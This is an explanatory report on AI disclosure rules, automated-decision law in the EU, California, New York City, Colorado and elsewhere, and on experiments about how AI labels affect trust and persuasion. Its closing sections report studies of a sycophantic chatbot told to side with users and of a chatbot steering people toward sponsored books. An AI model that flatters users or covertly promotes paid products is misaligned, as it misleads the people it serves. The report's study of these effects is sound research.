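Article 50(4) requires deployers to label published text that AI has generated or altered if the text informs the public about a matter of public interest. Such matters include public services, health, consumer safety, and economic or political developments that people may want to debate.

An AI-written page about housing benefit on a council's website would need a label, but a chatbot's answer to one resident would not, because only that resident can see it. The chatbot itself would still need a notice under Article 50(1). The labelling rule also doesn't cover ordinary advertising and product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or sustainability.

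A text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it or had editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI. The organisation should also publish the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible.

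If an Irish council uses AI to translate its benefits pages into Polish, the pages need no label as long as a Polish speaker who understands the benefits checks the translation and the council takes responsibility for it. If an employee then asks an AI to shorten a page and publishes the result unchecked, that exception no longer applies.

When people rely on a council's pages to claim money, reviewing those pages is more useful than labelling them. A council that labelled every page but skipped the reviews could still publish a wrong deadline.

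### California's right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, which became law in September 2026, combines a disclosure rule with a right to human help. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the US. According to the statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must also give a clear and conspicuous notice in the same medium as the conversation.

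The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, while California requires one only if people are likely to be misled. A chat window that leaves customers unsure whether they are talking to a person would need a notice in the EU but might not in California. A company that operates in both places can always give a notice, so that it doesn't have to decide whether one is required.

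A customer must be able to ask for a human through a simple command, menu option or spoken request during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an employee or other human representative within 15 minutes
- offer a specific appointment within one business day

A customer who asks at 10:00 on Tuesday might therefore speak to someone by 10:15, or get an appointment for 9:30 on Wednesday. A promise to call back at an unspecified time would not be enough. Once connected, the customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at any time, or more than an hour in total. Companies can show good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to meet these targets, so one slow answer on a busy day isn't necessarily a violation.

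The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can't sue under it. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and services that offer a free option. It applies only to businesses, so it doesn't cover schools or public bodies.

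Other California laws cover smaller companies too. An older law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. Another requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the governor has also signed SB 1119, which adds requirements to protect children who use companion chatbots.

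### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's consumer protection department proposed a rule that would cover far more companies. It has no revenue threshold and would apply to any company doing business in the city (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Companies would have to disclose when customer service is automated and let customers speak to a person instead. They would also have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions.

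New York City's proposed rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Failing to tell customers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice. A simple "press 1 for billing" system would need a notice in New York, although it needs none under Article 50.

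The penalties would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. These sums are small for a large company, unless the city counts each affected customer as a separate violation. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November and had not set a start date when it announced the proposal.

Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* reports that the proposal would require businesses to count interactions resolved without a transfer to a person, and interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. These counts could give regulators useful data, since repeat contacts are a check on closure rates. However, the required logs would not show whether the employee who finally took the call fixed the problem.

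### The industry's objections and the replies

Business groups argue that deadlines for human help are unworkable. *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition led by California's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" and predicted massive costs that would affect the price and quality of service. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that reaching a human can be difficult, but called the response times too rigid.

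Both objected to drafts from March 2026, and lawmakers later weakened the bill. The original version required a live representative within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill. The final law has a longer time limit, a good-faith standard and the option of an appointment.

The appointments could greatly reduce the cost. Suppose 120 customers ask for a person in the busiest hour, compared with 60 in an average hour, and each call takes 10 minutes. The company would need at least 20 employees at the peak to serve everyone immediately. If it moved half of the peak calls to quieter hours, it would need little more than 10.

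Software is also becoming less of an obstacle to handing customers over to a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Companies will still have to pay the employees who answer.

Another objection is that the rules cover too much. The US Chamber of Commerce made this argument about a separate set of AI bills before New York's city council. On its behalf, Tomkowitz (2026) warned in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that broad definitions could cover routine customer service tools, and asked for clear standards before enforcement begins. The same criticism applies to the city's customer service proposal, which covers ordinary phone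 menus. But a customer who can't get past a menu has the same problem whether or not it uses AI.

Supporters of the rules say people who need housing, health care or utilities can face serious consequences if they cannot reach a human. Samuel Levine, who heads New York's consumer department, accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds. The department cited research by Columbia Law School and a consumer group, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Some supporters also have a commercial or professional interest. The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored AB 1609, and call centre workers would benefit from a requirement to keep humans available.

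California's changes met many of the practical objections but weakened customers' right. The law doesn't require the person who answers to be able to fix the problem. A bank that wants the handover to help should let that employee see the whole chat and refund the £35 without sending the customer to another queue.

### Posing as a licensed professional

Sundaram reports that legislators in 37 US states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots. Some of the laws already in force deal with chatbots that present themselves as doctors or therapists.

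California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans developers and deployers from using terms that imply an AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The ban covers advertising and the system's own output. Nevada's AB 406 of 2025 bars AI providers from presenting a system as a therapist or as capable of professional mental health care. It also stops public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors.

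A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still deceive people in this way. One that introduces itself as "Dr Lee, your AI psychologist", for example, could break both laws. These laws don't cover a bank's chatbot that calls itself a "senior financial adviser", though general rules against misleading customers may.

Under Utah's 2025 amendments, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it when a customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, such as those that collect sensitive information and give personal medical, legal or financial advice.

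### Binding rules elsewhere

Maine passed a broader disclosure law in 2025. Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade must give a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe it is human. Unlike AB 1609, the law has no revenue threshold, but it gives consumers no right to reach a person.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

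### Who must say what

A company that works in several of these places can use one clear notice at the start of every chat and call, as long as the assistant also answers honestly when someone asks whether it is an AI. The company needs separate arrangements for published text and for access to a human.

| Rule | Who | What | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Provider of the system | The person is dealing with an AI | By the first interaction, when asked, and repeatedly in riskier settings | In the chat or call |
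| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployer that publishes unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | AI generated or altered the text | When a reader first sees it | With the text |
| California, AB 1609, from January 2027 | Business with over $500 million in revenue | The chatbot is not human, if customers are likely to be misled | No set moment, so the start is safest | In the same medium as the chatbot |
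| New York City, proposed | Company doing business in the city | The customer is not dealing with a human | At the start | In the automated service, including phone menus |
| Utah | Business using generative AI with consumers | The customer is dealing with AI | When the customer clearly asks | In the conversation |
| Utah | Person in a licensed occupation | The client is dealing with AI | At the start of a high-risk interaction | In writing in a chat, aloud on a call |
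| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot in trade | The consumer is not dealing with a human, if they might think so | No set moment, so the start is safest | Anywhere clear and conspicuous |
| South Korea | Business offering generative or high-impact AI | The product or service uses AI | In advance | Where users will see it before use |

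## When AI influences a decision about a person

Suppose a bank's AI assistant recommends refusing a loan, and an employee agrees and phones the customer. Article 50(1) requires no AI notice here, because the customer is talking to a human. But the AI may have determined the outcome, and other laws may entitle the customer to know that, to learn the reasons and to have a person review the case. These laws differ mainly in which decisions they cover and how much an employee must contribute before a decision counts as human.

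### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies when an automated output materially influences the decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Such a decision is covered even if an employee signs it.

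Many everyday uses fall outside it, including classroom personalisation, customer service triage and product recommendations. Refusing to refund a late fee probably does too, because the customer still has the same access to credit.

The law also excludes language systems that only give people information, answer questions or make recommendations, if nobody sells, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in such decisions. A bank therefore needs a written policy of this kind for its chatbot to qualify. If loan officers paste applications into the chatbot and ask whom to refuse, the exclusion probably no longer applies.

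Another exclusion covers tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. This could leave a gap, because a summary that omits a customer's good payment record might sway a loan officer as much as a score would.

| When | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| Before the AI influences a decision | Give a clear notice that it uses AI in such decisions, and explain how to learn more; a prominent public notice close to the transaction is enough |
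| Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Describe the decision and the AI's part in it, offer a simple way to get details of the system and the data, and explain the person's rights |
| When the person asks | Explain how to see and correct personal data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| For three years after the decision | Keep the records needed to show compliance |

An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or terms so much worse than those offered to similar customers that they limit access. People can correct factual errors, such as a wrong salary, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Lenders and schools can add the required information to notices they already send under federal law. Most health care providers and many insurers are largely exempt.

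Colorado's new law replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). Developers must still tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks, but a developer that has never tested for group disparities has none to report.

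Organisations remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law. Courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A bank that sends every required notice but never tests for bias could therefore still lose a discrimination case.

### The unfinished rules

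Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The office published a draft in August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific reasons for an adverse outcome, such as "your credit score and length of employment". A reference to internal policies would not be enough. If the decision rested on a score, the person would have to be shown the score. If it rested on an inference, such as a guess about someone's income from their address, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

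A deployer that can't accurately explain the main reasons for a decision would break the rule, so it can't rely on an explanation that the model writes. A bank will know why it refused a loan if it uses the model only to extract facts, such as income and missed payments, from documents and then applies fixed criteria to them.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) describes a presumption added in the October draft. The draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut this with evidence that, for example, staff independently reviewed substantial information or consistently applied a fixed cut-off.

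The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection has merit, since a model and a reviewer that each refuse 80% of applicants will agree in 68% of cases even if their decisions are unrelated. But the applicant can't see how the reviewer worked, while the deployer can keep records. The deployer could also get good evidence by hiding the AI's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers agree with 70% of the hidden recommendations and 95% of the visible ones, the AI is influencing them.

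The Chamber also opposes naming every source of personal data and disclosing final scores, which it fears could expose how fraud and credit models work. It wants organisations to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

In October EPIC, a US privacy group, called the rules a positive step but argued that many provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The allowance for fixed cut-offs could become a loophole if it covered cut-offs applied to an AI's score, because the decision would then depend on the model's assessment of the person rather than on a rule that people set, such as a minimum income.

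### xAI's lawsuit

Enforcement will probably begin after the law takes effect. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and equal protection. The US government joined the case on xAI's side and claimed that the act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI".

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reproduces the court's order of 27 April, which also covers the law that replaced the act. Once Colorado adopts its final rules, xAI has 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. The attorney general can't investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. If Colorado adopted the rules on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January to file, and the court would then need time to decide.

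The docket showed no such request by mid-November. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

The order pauses the attorney general's enforcement, but it doesn't postpone the law's start date. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 organisations will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The pause doesn't stop customers from suing under existing discrimination law.

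### California's narrower test

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
| The AI's role | It materially influences the decision | It makes the decision without human involvement |
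| Notice before use | Short | Detailed, including which data affect the output and how to opt out |
| Afterwards | Explanation of an adverse outcome, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Information about how the system reached its output |
| Avoiding or challenging the AI's decision | Human review after an adverse outcome | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

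California counts a decision as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A loan refusal that an employee has reviewed in this way could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California. Only Colorado's law covers insurance and public benefits. California's privacy act exempts much of the customer data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so its rules may not apply to many lending decisions.

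### What makes a human review meaningful

Colorado's law requires a reviewer who has the training and authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and doesn't default to the AI's output. The reviewer must also know the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output.

The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use an automated decision system for help. The organisation would have to acknowledge a request within 10 days, answer within 45 and, where possible, suspend the outcome in the meantime.

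The depth of the review could still vary a lot. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses somebody a store card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was too low, but doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. Such a review would catch a software fault, but not a credit score threshold that unfairly excludes one group. When a refusal denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a meaningful review is commercially reasonable.

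Like a teacher checking an AI's mark, the reviewer should read the original documents and record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output.

The organisation should also compare how often reviews change the result for each group. If reviewers overturn 20% of refusals for second-language applicants and 8% for everyone else, the first decisions may be treating second-language applicants worse. Staff should check a random sample of other refusals too.

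### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally bars decisions, such as refusing credit, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. People can also request meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

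Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, can apply even when a person is involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having an employee review the score may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough.

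The UK relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions as long as organisations tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning and choosing a student's level. The list also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits. The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

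From then on, providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, document the system, make sure it keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee it. If a system keeps learning in use, they will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later ones.

Deployers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, use suitable input data where they control it, and keep logs for at least six months. They will also have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, even if a human delivers it. This will close the gap left by Article 50(1) for the listed uses. People who suffer significant effects from a decision will be able to ask about the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Public bodies, and organisations that assess individuals' creditworthiness, will have to assess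 the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Some systems on the list are exempt from these duties because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. An organisation can also become a provider by repurposing a general chatbot. A university that prompts a chatbot to rank applicants would probably take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

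### Discrimination law

Discrimination law already applies to these decisions, whether or not a human approves them. It usually prohibits treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. It may also prohibit a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, unless the organisation can justify it. Europeans call this indirect discrimination and Americans call it disparate impact. A model that gives equally qualified applicants lower scores for non-native phrasing could be an example, even if it has no data on where they come from.

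EU law prohibits indirect discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in education and banking. Its rules on sex discrimination cover banking but not education. Its rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly cover employment, although many national laws go further. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers education and services more broadly, and public bodies, including most universities, must consider equality when they design their policies.

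In the United States, liability for intentional discrimination remains, but federal action against disparate impact, or unintended discriminatory effects, has shrunk. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but it couldn't repeal the statutes. Federal employment law explicitly allows disparate impact claims, and the Supreme Court upheld them for housing in 2015. In education, individuals have been unable to sue over unintended racial effects since 2001 under Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programs. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on such effects in December 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began moving to end disparate impact liability in lending with a proposed rule in November 2025.

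States can still act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. An American bank that stopped testing because of the federal change would risk enforcement by state regulators or a later federal administration.

These laws mainly address disparities between groups. If rewording changes decisions equally often in every group, or a slant harms all customers equally, there may be no discrimination, although consumer protection or data protection law could still apply. Correcting a disparity by adding points to applicants of one race can itself be unlawful. It is safer to remove the cause, for example by no longer scoring writing style when the course doesn't require it.

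### A university that ranks applicants

Suppose a nursing school has 5,000 applicants for 500 places. A model scores each application out of 100, staff read the 1,500 with the highest scores, and the school rejects the other 3,500 unread.

In Colorado, the school must give notice beforehand and explain each adverse outcome because the ranking materially influences an admission decision. California's rules would not cover a nonprofit or public school but could cover a large for-profit one. That school may not have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the system solely to assess ability for admission and the system works without unlawful discrimination. An Irish school would need one of Article 22's exceptions for the 3,500 automatic rejections, and it is doubtful that they are necessary for a contract. The school would do better to have staff read every application. From December 2027,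 the high-risk rules would also apply to it.

The school could put this notice on the application form: "We use an AI system to score applications. Staff read the 1,500 with the highest scores and decide whom to admit. We reject the others without a person reading them. Follow this link to see what data the system uses and how to ask for a human review."

A rejection might read: "We have not offered you a place on the nursing course. An AI system scored your application 61 out of 100, and staff read only applications that scored 68 or more. The main reasons for your score were your biology grade and your limited care experience. You can use this link to find out about the system, see and correct your data, or ask a person to review your application."

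These reasons must be the real ones, so the school should score biology and care experience separately and add up the points with ordinary software. If 4% of the 3,500 ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the total will be 70 hours.

For each applicant, the school should keep:

- the application as the model received it, and the versions of the model and prompt
- the score for each criterion, the cut-off and the name of whoever set it
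- whether a person read the application, and what they decided
- the notices, any corrections, and the evidence and reasons behind any review

It should also keep its bias tests and have staff read 200 randomly chosen unread applications without seeing the scores. If staff would have shortlisted 10 of these, the model is probably excluding between 100 and 300 such applicants in all.

### A bank adviser who reads out a recommendation

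A bank adviser's duties when using a language model depend on what the model recommends. A customer can turn down a suggested savings account, but may have no choice if the bank follows a recommendation to refuse a loan.

| Rule | The model suggests a savings account | The model recommends refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI notice, Article 50(1) | Not required, because the adviser is human | Not required, for the same reason |
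| Colorado | Not a consequential decision, since it is a product recommendation | Notice, explanation and rights apply if the output materially influences the refusal |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Unlikely to apply | Applies if the adviser can't change the result or merely follows it |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Unlikely to apply | Apply if the model assesses the customer's creditworthiness |
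| Discrimination law | Applies | Applies |

No rule in the table specifically requires the adviser to mention AI when suggesting the account, but the adviser could easily say, "An AI system suggested this account from our own range. I've checked it against what you told me, and I can show you the alternatives."

In Colorado, the bank would give the general notice with the loan application. If the bank refuses the loan, the adviser might say, "An AI system recommended that we decline your loan. I reviewed your application and made the final decision. The main reasons are your existing debts and two missed payments this year. We'll send you this in writing, with details of the system and instructions for correcting your data or asking another person to review the decision." The bank can combine the written notice with the one federal credit law already requires.

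An adviser who can only read from the screen must not claim to have reviewed the application. An honest adviser would say, "An AI system made this decision. I can't change it, but I can pass your case to someone who can."

The bank should keep:

- the customer's data and the recommendation exactly as the adviser saw it, with the versions of the model and prompt
- the adviser's provisional view, recorded before the recommendation appeared
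- the final decision, who made it and why
- what the adviser told the customer, and a copy of the written notice
- any correction or review, with the result

The bank can use these records to check whether advisers exercise their own judgement. Suppose they disagree with the model in 15% of cases before seeing its recommendation but overrule it in only 1% afterwards. Some of those who changed their minds will have noticed a fact they had missed, but others may be deferring to the model. To test for this, the bank can include deliberately wrong recommendations in training exercises and count how many the advisers catch.

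## What disclosure does to trust and behaviour

An AI notice can satisfy the law without changing anything for the people who read it. A notice can have at least four aims, and whether it works depends on which one it is meant to serve.

| Aim | What should change if the notice works |
|---|---|
| Informed choice | People know that they are dealing with an AI, and those who would rather not can leave or ask for a person |
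| Better-judged trust | People rely less on wrong answers, but not on right ones |
| Less undue influence | Slanted or flattering answers move people less |
| Accountability | People who get a bad answer know whom to challenge, and do so |

### Choice, and the cost in sales

The best-known experiment predates today's language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call with a fixed structure from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

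Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure clearly affected their choices, but it is harder to say whether they chose better. Luo and colleagues attribute this reaction to a bias against machines, because the chatbot was objectively competent. But a chatbot that sells well doesn't necessarily give good advice, and people may reasonably not want sales calls from a machine.

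*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller loss in a later experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself at the start. They had more reason to stay on the line because they already worked with the platform and the calls could lead to paid work, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that people have become used to AI since 2019.

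Both studies found ways to reduce the loss, but neither method is a good model for a bank. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call helped, but EU law requires that people get the notice by their first interaction. Xu and colleagues added interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech. This raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and made conversations 24.9% longer, and results improved even when the chatbot identified itself. They suggest that drivers trusted the human-sounding chatbot more. That extra trust came from how it spoke, not from better service, and someone who missed the notice could more easily mistake the chatbot for a person.

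Neither study covers customers who start the conversation themselves. Someone who opens a chat to ask about a £35 fee wants an answer, so they will probably put up with a chatbot for longer than someone who gets an unexpected call.

### Trust in people who admit using AI

An adviser or teacher who discloses using AI also reveals something about their own work. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The chatbot company Datbot puts the drop at 18% among investors judging an advertiser and 20% among graphic designers' clients.

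Framing the disclosure differently didn't prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making it compulsory. Schilke and Reimann found that people who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but still lost some. They attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI for the work isn't quite legitimate. The University of Arizona explains that keeping quiet is also risky, because the findings suggest that trust falls even further if people discover the AI use later.

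Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier experiments on labels, including one in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of only eight students, participants trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, partly because they feared that a person would judge them for asking.

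In professional advice, the trust lost by disclosing AI use has to be weighed against the trust lost through mistakes. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that errors lowered people's trust in an adviser and made them less likely to use the adviser again. An adviser who catches more errors with AI could therefore gain more trust than they lose by disclosing it, though nobody has shown that this happens.

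### Students who think a person is helping them

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) separated the effect of the AI label from the quality of the help. One person tutored 27 computer science students by text in two sessions, posing as an AI in one of them. The students' median score for connection with the tutor was 19 out of 24 when the tutor was presented as human and 16 when presented as an AI. Their sense of their own competence was the same in both sessions. None of the differences remained significant after correction, but a study of 27 students could easily have missed a moderate effect.

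In interviews, eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. Others found a human tutor stressful because they worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions. A school that offers both AI and human help should therefore tell students clearly which one they are getting, so that they can choose.

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults feedback on a programming tutorial. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all of it, but some people were told it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this or were unsure spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with 12 for people who knew the feedback came from an AI and waited equally long for it. The difference wasn't significant after the planned correction. The comparison also leaves out everyone who disbelieved the human label, and people who believe what they are told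 may differ in other ways.

Those disbelievers made up 46% of the group with the human label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who were openly told about the AI, and 26% said they skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. They may already have been more sceptical or less interested, although they looked similar on everything the researchers measured beforehand. A teacher who passes off AI comments as their own still risks this reaction from students who suspect the truth.

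### Whether a label weakens persuasion

People may find a message just as convincing when they know it comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author.

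The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no detectable difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. The results rule out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points compared with no label. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the AI an "expert" may have protected its authority, and few participants would have had firm views on these policies. A plainer label on a more familiar subject could therefore have a different effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes another experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI.

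In live chats about a real personal conflict, a basic notice also had no detectable effect on people's trust, their belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" with 2,610 people, who talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Many participants had probably already assumed that they were talking to an AI, so the banner gave them little new information.

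### The incentive to disclose faintly

A company that loses sales by disclosing clearly has a reason to make the disclosure easy to miss, perhaps with a small grey label beside a human name and photo. Advertising studies suggest how large the loss may be. The Decoder reports one in which labelling advertisements as AI-generated cut clicks by 31%. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes another in which the label reduced the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, with a larger effect for handmade products. The loss isn't inevitable, since *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites advertising research that found both positive and negative effects.

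Companies may also overestimate how visible their notices are. According to Aissist, which sells AI for customer service, a 2026 Twilio survey found that 81% of brands said their AI identified itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers agreed. The two groups weren't describing the same conversations, and consumers may have forgotten some notices. Still, a gap that large suggests many people miss the notices. A regulator or buyer should therefore check how many customers know afterwards that they dealt with an AI, as well as whether the notice appears on the screen.

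### Whether the lost trust was earned

One reply to these companies is that they had no right to customers' trust if it was based on a mistake. This is convincing when the mistake affected the person's decision. Customers who would have hung up on a machine should have had the chance to do so, however good it was at selling. The reply is also convincing when an assistant's answers are slanted or less reliable than a person's, because lower trust is then more accurate.

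The reply is weaker when a notice makes people doubt sound help. In the study by Vu and colleagues, the same person tutored every student, so a lower rating for the "AI" couldn't reflect a less capable tutor. Students who wanted a tutor to care about them still had a good reason to prefer a human. But a tenant who ignores the correct deadline for a benefits appeal because an AI supplied it doesn't benefit from the distrust.

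People also can't judge an employee's work fairly if the notice doesn't say what the employee did. Teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) expected students to discount feedback that a teacher hadn't read. The paper argues that a label mentioning only AI hides the teacher's work, and that teachers can show it by describing what they checked and corrected. A teacher could write, "An AI drafted these comments. I read your essay, removed two of them and rewrote the one on your conclusion." In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students accepted AI marks for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted.

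A statement like the teacher's also helps accountability, because it tells the student whose judgement to challenge. None of these experiments measured whether notices lead to more complaints or appeals. Notices could even lead to fewer, since the studies in *For Me or Against Me?* found that people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily from an AI than from a human. A notice about a decision should therefore explain how to contest it.

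### General and specific notices

Warning people about a particular weakness changes their opinion of an assistant more than a general notice does. When Ibrahim and colleagues added a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", people trusted it less and thought it less objective. But they were no more willing to make amends and no less sure that they were right, although the results don't rule out a small benefit. They also felt just as understood by the chatbot, which may be why flattery still works on people who know about it.

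Naming a commercial interest had a similarly limited effect in the book experiment, where "Sponsored" labels helped people identify promoted books but didn't significantly reduce how many chose one. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by almost the same amount whether the chatbot had steered them with or without labels. Many people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

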